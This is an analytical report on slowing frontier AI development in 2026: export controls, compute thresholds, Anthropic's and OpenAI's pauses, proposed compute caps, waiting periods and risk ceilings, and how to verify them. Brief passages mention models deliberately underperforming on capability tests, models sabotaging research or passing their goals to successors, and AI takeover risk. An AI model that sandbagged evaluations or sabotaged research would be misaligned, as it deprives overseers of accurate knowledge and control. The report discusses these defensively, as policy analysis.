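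### Whether the controls made Chinese laboratories more efficient

Many people concluded from DeepSeek's V3 model that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to use limited hardware more efficiently. Some direct evidence supports this. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which exchange data with other chips in the same server at less than half the speed of H100s. Its technical report describes how the engineers coped with slow communication. They used at most four servers to process each piece of text, reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for handling messages, and scheduled calculations so that chips kept working while they waited for data. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on chips, not a shortage of money.

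But much of V3's efficiency has other causes. The mixture-of-experts design is years older than the controls, and algorithms were already improving about 2.8-fold per year before the controls began. Engineers everywhere look for such savings because a company that halves the cost of a training run can do twice as many on the same budget.

Amodei made this argument in January 2025. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3 was also weaker than the best American models, which he thought accounted for another factor of two. V3 would therefore be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as American models from a year before. At the slower rate of 2.8-fold a year, the factor would be 5.6 instead of eight. Amodei put the cost of one such model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a few tens of millions of dollars, and DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final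 run at about $5.6 million. If Sonnet cost $40 million, it cost about seven times as much as that run, which is close to the trend at either rate.

Amodei supports export controls, so he had a reason to play down any sign that they had failed. His argument also works only if DeepSeek's figure is right and covers the same kinds of cost as the figures he compares it with. But it does show that V3 needs no special explanation. The controls most likely changed what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, especially communication between chips, and added less to the total gain than the headlines suggested. No Chinese laboratory of similar skill had unlimited chips, so DeepSeek has no direct comparison.

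Tighter controls might have led to fewer new methods. According to Barnett's figures, DeepSeek needed a fair amount of compute to develop most of its new methods.

### The Chinese lag after four years of controls

Chinese laboratories should have fallen further behind if the controls had slowed them a lot. In January 2025 Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he most recently estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. ChinaTalk's figure of six to seven months is at the low end of that range. These rough judgements don't show the gap clearly growing or shrinking.

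A steady lag is surprising if the leading American laboratories have 16 times as much compute. Copying probably explains part of it. ChinaTalk thinks the lag would be twice as long if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American models and methods, and OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. The controls may therefore have widened the gap between what each side could build alone, while copying kept the actual lag from growing. The controls may also have stopped Chinese laboratories from catching up completely, in which case they worked even though the lag stayed the same.

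US export controls on chips restrict only one side, so they show how that side redirects its effort but offer little evidence about a limit that applies to both. Chinese companies lost access to the best chips and, as one would expect, put effort into efficiency, distillation and domestic chips. American companies faced no cap and kept building data centres.

In Che and Gale's auction model, a cap on the weaker rival alone lowers total spending because the weaker rival gives up more often. China did not give up under the controls, perhaps partly because they gave its government a second aim, independence from American suppliers. The model leaves out such an aim because its rivals compete for a single prize.

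### Legal thresholds that trigger duties

Lawmakers have also used training compute thresholds in general AI laws. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

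In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold to decide which developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

Under all of these thresholds, a developer can still train as large a model as it likes if it does the required paperwork and tests. The law therefore limits the training of large models only to the extent that these duties are expensive, and they are not expensive for a company that spends billions on compute. Such a company would lose far more by shrinking its best model to avoid the tests than by carrying them out.

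By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The leading developers passed it without visible hesitation, and there is little sign that anyone has designed a frontier model to stay under it.

Some capable models fall below the European threshold for reasons other than avoiding its duties. Training a model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek trained it before the duties applied, on chips that it had trouble getting.

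A better test would be to look for bunching, as economists do when they study taxes. If developers were avoiding the duties, there would be unusually many models just below 10^25 FLOP and unusually few just above. The test should focus on smaller companies, because the fixed cost of compliance is a larger share of their budgets. But it is getting harder to run, because many companies no longer publish how much compute they use, and models now get much of their capability from compute used at inference, which the thresholds don't count.

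### OpenAI's pauses

The voluntary limits of 2026 went further, because they stopped work that the companies would otherwise have done. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks in the summer. In September it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's claim that the second pause had a "real competitive cost".

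Public rankings show little sign that the pause set OpenAI back. In November its best public model tied with Anthropic's for first place on Epoch's index. The pause may still have had an effect, since the November model may have finished most of its training before September, and OpenAI might have held first place alone without the pause. But a laboratory can evidently stop for a while and remain at the frontier, which is less consistent with a race in which the first to fall behind loses everything.

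OpenAI also made the decision without knowing whether its rivals were holding themselves to similar standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* summarises the company's complaint that a laboratory slowing down alone cannot tell whether others are doing the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, OpenAI was pacing without being able to observe its rivals, which is when pacing is most likely to break down.

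The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 does not fill this gap, because each company can still decide what to train and when.

### What Anthropic stopped and what it left open

Anthropic's restraint began with its Mythos model, which it held back from February to June 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In June, Anthropic made its first pledge to slow down, on the condition that every rival did too. The pledge commits the company to little, since a single rival's refusal would void it. But it is also what a player in a prisoner's dilemma should offer, because it promises cooperation without the risk of cooperating alone.

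By September Amodei wanted more than this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His second essay, published on 30 November, announced three limits that Anthropic had adopted without waiting for anyone else. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* sets out their terms:

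| Limit | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | Using a newly trained frontier model for research that makes later models more capable | Safety work with the new model, and capability research with older models |
| Delay in pretraining, by at least six weeks | The first stage of training for the next model, which moves from November to January | Other research and development |
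| Hold on general release | Offering new frontier models to the general public | Sales of current models, and work inside the company |

Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in pretraining, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

The company used some of the time to redirect its own staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These others come from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The organisers of the 2023 open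 letter hoped for this kind of redirection.

Mathur also reports that before Anthropic uses a significant algorithmic advance in training, it now assesses how the advance affects safety and how easy the resulting models are to monitor. A company that delays a training run still has its main alternative, adopting every new method immediately, and Anthropic's assessment puts at least some check on that.

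### How much time the Anthropic measures would cost

Amodei says the six-week delay in pretraining is substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it matters much less than it sounds. In his group's model of AI progress, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

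The six-week delay would set Anthropic back by less than six weeks because its researchers can redirect their work to improving methods, running experiments and preparing data. The January run should therefore start from a better recipe than the November run would have had. If a 42-day delay sets progress back three days, the company recovers about 93% of the lost time. This is a model's projection and has not been observed, but it fits Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs are a small part of research compute.

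The model also assumes that the people who stay on capability work are as productive as before. Moving more than 100 specialists off that work might delay Anthropic more than the late start does.

The waiting period looks more effective, although it is shorter. Lifland projects that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the rule would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delay can exceed 14 days because the rule applies again to each new model.

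An outside measurement of Anthropic's pace of progress indicates what is at stake in each wait. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI.

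Suppose that means progress has gone from a speed of 1 to 2, and that AI supplies 0.8 of the increase. Removing all AI help would lower the speed to 1.2, and 14 days at that speed would delay progress by 5.6 days. The rule removes only the newest model, so each wait should currently cause a shorter delay. The rule's effect would grow as new models did more of the research or improved more on their predecessors.

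METR's finding also shows that a company can slow down by one measure while speeding up by others. Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier during the months when its chief executive called for a slowdown and the company decided to postpone its next training run. METR's visit ended before the original start date for that run, so the acceleration does not show that the delay failed. But any slowdown from the delay would start from a much faster pace than a year earlier.

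### What rivals did in the same weeks

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that restraint could spread from one laboratory to others. If it has spread, rivals should have slowed down after Anthropic or OpenAI did. The table lists what each laboratory did in 2026.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Holds back Mythos | |
| Summer | | OpenAI stops training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks |
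| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | Altman and Hassabis endorse the call |
| Later in September | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models during the month |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Discloses the delay in pretraining on 26 October; releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
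| 22 November | | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes shared capability thresholds |
| 30 November | Announces the waiting period, the delay and the hold on releases | OpenAI calls for limits on superintelligence and promises to publish its perplexity scores |

The count of Google's models comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. It is not a strong source, but its count is consistent with the surge in releases that Amar Ujala recorded for the same weeks. The commentary also quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

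Rival AI developers copied each other's statements more readily than they copied pauses. Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours, according to Trent's (2026) sceptical post, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also describes competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. Google's releases show no sign of a slowdown.

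They also don't show that Google sped up to take advantage of its rivals' restraint. A model released in October may have begun training in the spring, before any of the pauses. Releases in the autumn of 2026 mostly reflect decisions made earlier in the year. Any response to Anthropic's November measures would show up in 2027, in the dates and sizes of new training runs, which outsiders cannot easily see.

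OpenAI's September pause is the strongest candidate for restraint spreading from one company to another, because it came in the same month as Amodei's first essay. But OpenAI had already paused once before the essay and gave its own safety and security work as the reason. Three or four companies and a handful of events are too few to distinguish imitation from a shared reaction to the same dangers.

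Gan's model predicts roughly this pattern, in which rivals slow down only somewhat when one laboratory cuts its research sharply. Real companies could easily be responding by that much without outsiders being able to see it.

### Whether anyone can check a delay

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot know whether Anthropic's pause happened. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic draws the line between capability research, which has to wait, and safety research, which does not. The essay says an evaluator could judge where the line falls, but Tech Trenches finds nothing in it about anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of which jobs used the new model.

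The timing adds to the suspicion. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, which listed the decision to postpone pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft among the risks. Five weeks later, and eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic presented the same decision as evidence of responsibility.

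The prospectus is also the best evidence against the charge that Anthropic invented the delay. A company that misleads investors in such a document can face lawsuits and penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The length of the delay remains unverified, as does whether the run would have been ready in November anyway. A company running late for technical reasons could describe the delay as caution.

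Anthropic's share price doesn't help in judging the cost of the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to ABC News, but investors had known about the delay for a month, and funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares that day.

Amodei agrees with part of the criticism. Tech Trenches quotes his own essay against him, where he wrote that the public should not rely only on big technology firms to regulate themselves. Amodei asks for laws that would require every frontier company to admit independent evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also says that the danger of losing control depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. On this view, the voluntary measures are a trial of rules he wants the government to enforce, and the lack of outside checks is a reason to pass those laws.

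Evaluators already work inside AI companies, but the companies' need for secrecy still limits what they can see and publish. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have given them, though he finds that it falls short of the promised access "like an employee", because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. After METR's visit, for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's summary. Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between inspection and secrecy in arms control.

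METR's visit also ended before November, so METR could not have confirmed that Anthropic skipped the run planned for that month. That would be much easier to check than the 14-day rule. A frontier pretraining run occupies a very large number of chips for a long time, so an evaluator with access to a company's data centre records could tell whether one had started. The 14-day rule concerns what researchers do with a model on chips that would be in use either way, so an evaluator would have to look at individual jobs and judge their purpose.

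OpenAI has instead promised to release its perplexity scores over time, although they are commercially sensitive, so that others can see how fast its models are improving. Diario TI points out that outsiders cannot reproduce the scores, because they come from OpenAI's internal code. It also reports that OpenAI's Pachocki admits perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and keep improving its models through reasoning, even though a limit on outcomes is supposed to prevent that kind of substitution.

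### Holding back releases while using models inside the company

A release limit differs from a limit on training because the company already has the model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the hold Anthropic announced in November is meant to let its safety and security measures keep up with development. The hold lasts until the company is better at detecting misuse. This is a sensible precaution against criminals who would use a new model for cyberattacks. Whether it slows the race depends on what the company does with the model during the hold.

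Developers can use an unreleased model internally to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. If AI use is the main reason that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, a hold on releases alone would leave that source of speed intact. The hold could even speed up development, because chips that would have served customers could be used for research.

Larsen and Dean describe an illustrative company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. If a hold on new releases lowered customer demand by a quarter and the company gave the freed compute to capabilities research, that research would rise from 64% to almost 69% of compute, an increase of about 7%. The increase would be smaller if customers were content with older models. Anthropic's customers may be, since its current models remain on sale.

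Some evidence suggests that the most capable models are already unavailable to the public. The publisher's note to Littlejohn's *Society Is Not Software* quotes an Axios report that unreleased models are becoming so powerful that many employees doubt they can ever be released safely. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't identify any company or model. If it is accurate, public rankings understate how fast the most advanced models are improving and how intense the race is, and a wider hold on releases would make the rankings even less informative.

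A release limit can still slow development in three ways. First, it cuts income, because customers pay more for a better model, and a company with less income can buy fewer chips. Amodei's remark about Mythos suggests that this loss of income is real, though a company that has just raised $81 billion by going public can bear it for some time. Second, a release limit deprives weaker rivals of a model to distil. If Chinese laboratories are as close as they are half because they learn from American work, a long hold by all the American leaders would hurt them more than the leaders. Third, it removes one reason to hurry, since a laboratory gains little by finishing a model a month before its rival if neither can sell it. This third effect requires a common rule, because while Google keeps releasing models, a company that holds back alone loses customers without reducing the pressure on anyone.

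Anthropic's measures partly restrict how the company uses its models internally. The 14-day rule applies to research inside the company whether or not a model is on sale, and the delayed internal deployment kept staff from making full use of at least one model. These are the parts of the package that act on recursive self-improvement, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Rivals can see within hours if a company breaks a promise not to release a model, but outsiders cannot trace a model's use inside a research cluster.

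## Projected effects of the limits now proposed

Most of the limits now proposed for American AI companies apply to their internal research. No government has imposed any of these limits yet, so estimates of their effects are projections, and most come from the people who designed the limits.

### What each design limits

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described several ways the US government could slow American AI companies. One would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Another would allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. If a government could run it well, the group would prefer a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. In November Larsen and Dean proposed a simpler compute rule that would cap the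 share used for capability research and require audited disclosures.

Amodei outlined a possible law on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and let the government block models that fail independent tests. Companies would have to admit evaluators and meet safety thresholds before going further. The law could also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.

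Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, prefers an absolute limit on how much compute a company can use for research and development in a year. The company would pay a rising tax as it approached the limit. A separate cap would apply to single training runs.

| Design | What it limits | What it leaves open | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research | Share of compute | Buying more chips, better methods | An outside auditor |
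| Minimum shares for customers and published safety work | Share of compute, indirectly | The same, plus learning from customers | Auditors inside the company |
| Nine-month rule | AI help with research | Human research, large training runs | Auditors who see how staff use models |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Help from the newest model | Help from older models | Evaluators inside the company; an agency could extend the wait |
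| Cap and tax on research compute | Total amount of compute | Serving customers, methods published elsewhere | A regulator using company records |
| Risk ceiling | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Any method that assessors judge safe enough | Several outside assessors |

### How a 15% cap might become a year's delay

Larsen and Dean "roughly estimate" that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the period when AI systems take over AI research and each advance speeds up the next. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

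Their group's model of AI progress contains a feedback loop. Companies use research compute to run experiments, train models and operate the AI systems that help researchers. A company with less research compute improves its methods more slowly and trains weaker models, which contribute less to the next round of research. The group's August projections start from the median assumptions of two of its forecasters, so they depend on those forecasters' views on how fast the loop would run.

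Simple arithmetic, separate from that model, shows why a delay of about a year is plausible. The illustrative company in Larsen and Dean's proposal spends 64% of its compute on capability research, and Anthropic's split seems similar. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while serving customers took at most 27%.

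Cutting research's share of a company's compute from 64% to 15% reduces its research compute to less than a quarter of what it was. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumed in his model of three racing laboratories, its research compute will run about 12.6 months behind where it would otherwise have been, so its progress can be delayed by at most that much. The lag in progress builds up gradually because the company keeps what it learned before the cap. Gan's formula gives a delay of about nine months for a takeoff that would otherwise have lasted 18 months.

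The result is sensitive to how fast compute grows. The table shows the longest delay, in months, that this arithmetic allows.

| Total compute doubles every | 20% cap | 15% cap | 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 13 | 22 |
| 9 months | 15 | 19 | 33 |
| 12 months | 20 | 25 | 44 |

A share cap therefore works best when chips are scarce. It also gives companies a reason to buy more chips, since a company that doubles its compute may double its research. The delay would also shrink if engineers found better methods faster under the cap than they would have without it.

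Another weakness of any fixed share, according to the AI Futures Project, is that most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time late in the takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems are more useful for safety research. The starting date matters for the same reason. The group's members have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for when AI will fully automate software engineering. A cap that starts well before then would mostly delay that milestone and would add less time to the dangerous period after it.

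### Research disguised as something else

A company trying to evade a 15% cap would most likely label capability work as something else, or do it on computers outside the company. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long. Any job that improves capability would count as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capped category. An auditor would check the figures, and the company would face legal penalties if they were false.

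Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version could not verify a real slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of all compute, capability research could use 21% instead of 15%, and the longest delay in the first row of the table would fall from 13 months to 10. Some of this error can arise without a conspiracy, because a researcher whose project could plausibly go in either category will tend to choose the one with room left.

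Companies could get around a minimum share of compute for customers in a different way. An outside firm could buy access to a company's model, use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the company. The company could also train on records of what its customers do. The AI Futures Project proposes banning both practices and relying on auditors, whistleblower protections and harsh penalties to enforce the bans. Even if a temporary rule reserved all compute for customers, companies could generate training data before it took effect.

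The cap is intended to redirect compute to customers, which would slow the race for capability but intensify the race for customers. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing capacity than it has, so it could probably sell a good part of the compute a cap freed. But raising customers' share of compute from 27% to 70% would more than double their supply, and companies would probably have to cut prices to sell it all.

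The obvious risk of the safety minimum is that companies will label capability work as safety research. The AI Futures Project would guard against this by requiring companies to publish the code and results, so that a company would fund any hidden capability research alone but share the benefit with every rival. This works only if the publication rule is strict, but a strict rule could make the safety research less useful, since a company will not run experiments on its best production code if it then has to reveal that code. The group suggests starting at 5% of compute, letting auditors approve some redactions, and moving to 25% once the arrangement works. In its projections, it assumes that safety research would still help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the 5% that the rule officially allows.

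A safety minimum alone might not slow the race. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. If it comes from customers, companies reach each level of capability on the same date as before. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 51%, provided companies do most of the extra safety work early. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule he tested that also cut capability research. These figures depend on his assumptions about how well safety research works and how much service customers can lose, but they suggest that a race can become safer without slowing down. If companies also had to reserve a minimum share for customers, they would have to take the safety share from capability research.

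### Keeping the newest models out of research

The nine-month rule, Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's own 14-day rule are the same kind of limit with different lengths of time. Each makes AI research rely on older models. How much this slows progress depends on how much better the newest model is at research than the newest one the rule allows.

If the newest model would let a company work 25% faster, a 60-day wait would set the company back 12 days and a 90-day wait 18 days. If the model would double the company's speed, the same waits would set it back 30 and 45 days. The rule therefore slows development more when models improve faster. The AI Futures Project thinks this could win over people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development, since they would expect the rule to slow companies very little.

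The group projects that the nine-month rule would allow faster progress than the group's compute minimums at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. The public would often get a model before its developer could use it for research, which would give outsiders more time to notice problems. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares his waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would give people time to study a model before the model helps build the next one.

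Companies under such a rule could hire more researchers or run older models for longer on each problem. They could also describe AI research as some other kind of work. Auditors would have to review what a model did and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the AI Futures Project believes they could learn to do. The project would like to exempt safety research and testing, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. The law would also need to define a new model clearly, because developers often keep training a model after deploying it.

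### A fixed cap, a tax and the risk of a surge

Calero bases his case for a gradual limit on what he calls critical windows, the levels of capability at which preparation does the most good because the danger is close enough to study but has not yet arrived. A six-month pause long before such a window achieves little. If companies use up the resulting overhang during the window, society gets less time there than it would have had without a pause. Calero would rather start the limit before the window and let the cap rise slowly through it.

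He adds a tax because a cap fixes the amount of research compute, while a tax sets a price on it and lets companies choose the amount. As research becomes more valuable, companies will pay more tax to do more of it. This reduces the overhang, but it also makes the tax less effective at slowing progress. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely, which would give them a commercial reason to invest in safety.

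Calero expects companies to report research as customer service or to split into several firms, each with its own cap. A regulator could treat related firms as one and estimate research compute by subtracting customer use from the total. The cap on single training runs is a backstop, since a very large run is hard to disguise. He also accepts that a cap on each company would bind only the leaders and let others catch up, which could produce the levelling effect.

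All compute limits risk a sudden acceleration in AI development when they end. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this problem with the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China, which would pause software progress while both countries built up huge amounts of compute. If the deal collapsed, all that compute could make an intelligence explosion much faster. A domestic share cap has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A company that went from 15% back to 64% would more than quadruple its research compute overnight. For the international deal, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. It considers this less necessary for a domestic limit, which it does not expect to last as long.

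### Thresholds for capability and risk

A capability threshold lets companies choose their methods but stops them, or puts them under stricter rules, when their models reach a certain level. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a conditional version. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous. If companies crossed a threshold, it would give them incentives to move resources to safety or to wider use of existing AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they would wait for such a trigger because they are not sure that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the harm a badly designed rule could do.

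Companies close to a threshold would have a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. Auditors could briefly train a model on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden abilities. They could also use AI systems to search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Keeping the test questions private would also help.

A risk ceiling would allow fast progress when assessors judged it safe, and it is the only one of these designs that rewards a company for choosing a less efficient but safer kind of model. The AI Futures Project derives its ceiling of 1% a month from an example in which regulation cuts the total risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42%. If the ceiling slowed them so that the same progress took 30 months, the total would be about 60%.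 A monthly ceiling therefore has to fall as the race gets longer, or the added months of risk will offset the safety that the delay was meant to provide.

The figure also depends on people's judgement, because nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened. The AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several assessors with access to each company. It admits that companies would press them for low numbers and that a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit is harder to abuse in this way because it applies the same number to everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly doubts that anyone could specify the risk reports in Amodei's outline in a way that companies could not game.

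The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Independent organisations licensed by the government would assess the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Enforcing the ban would require a test for whether a system had reached that level.

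### Whether anyone can verify the limits

Compute is the easiest thing to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure it and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. But most of the new proposals depend on how a company uses its compute, which is harder to check.

Some firms are developing tools to verify compliance with such limits. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software from Lucid Computing that runs in a protected part of a chip and reports only whether the chip is training a model. Amodo Design's method repeats parts of a computation to confirm that a data centre ran the approved model. Either tool could reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy that has troubled arms control. But neither can find a hidden data centre, and both need the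 inspected party's cooperation. The same article reports that RAND researchers think full verification would take at least six layers, including staff interviews and intelligence work.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies would be enough for domestic rules. Few such auditors exist. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the main evaluators are small organisations, mostly nonprofits, and that nobody has settled who should pay them, what they may see or whom they report to. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If employees think that talking to evaluators could get them fired, auditors will learn less, whatever access the company promises.

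The companies that signed the White House accord have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Those auditors could later check whether the companies comply with a limit on the pace of AI development.

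### Whether a domestic limit would favour China

If American companies alone slowed down, China might overtake them. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because it would have less to copy. The project concludes that a domestic limit can gain a year or so of extra time at most. If China came close to taking the lead, American companies could speed up again.

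ChinaTalk also expects limits on compute or on AI help with research to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up most of its compute falls back only a few steps. Delays in release could leave the lead about the same, since Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to learn from.

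How tight a limit the United States could accept depends on its lead in chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts that lead at about nine to one and argues that it is large enough to allow pacing. The table is a simple arithmetic test of this argument. It shows how much compute the United States would use for capability research for each unit that China used, if Chinese laboratories devoted 64% of their compute to it.

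| US lead in total compute | No limit | 15% cap | 5% left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 9.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 to 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With a nine-to-one lead, American companies together would still have twice as much research compute as China under a 15% cap, but less than China if only 5% remained. The American companies also work separately, so if China pooled its compute, one of the objections Parrack considers, each of three equal American companies under the 15% cap would have only 70% as much as the Chinese project.

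The bottom row is a real possibility. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites an estimate that looser chip exports could cut America's lead from between ten and thirty to one to about two to one. It expects the safety laws then under discussion to add only 1% or 2% to the cost of training. A 15% cap would be a far heavier burden than the testing and reporting those laws require, and the essay accepts that much stronger rules could matter. But the comparison shows that an American government worried about China could lose more through its export policy than through moderate safety rules. Amodei supports bills to restrain China alongside his proposed speed limit.

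The risk of theft could also reduce how much the United States would lose by slowing down. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services. If a company rushed to build a very capable model, China might steal it, so taking time to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead.

### Antitrust law and the position of the leaders

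American companies that agree among themselves to slow AI development risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output, which the act was meant to prevent. An agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output is illegal, however good the reason for it. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, a court weighs its benefits against the harm to competition.

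Under antitrust law, a promise to slow development together is much riskier for companies than a promise to invest in safety research together while each sets its own timetable. The law thus steers companies towards agreements that don't limit the pace of the race. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, and Amodei has said that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver. In 1969, the cigarette companies asked Congress for a similar exemption before they would agree to stop advertising on television.

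A limit imposed by law avoids this problem because companies would not have to agree on anything. Audited disclosure might reduce it, since each company could publish its own figures without a joint promise. Larsen and Dean hope that a company that can prove it has slowed down will encourage others to follow.

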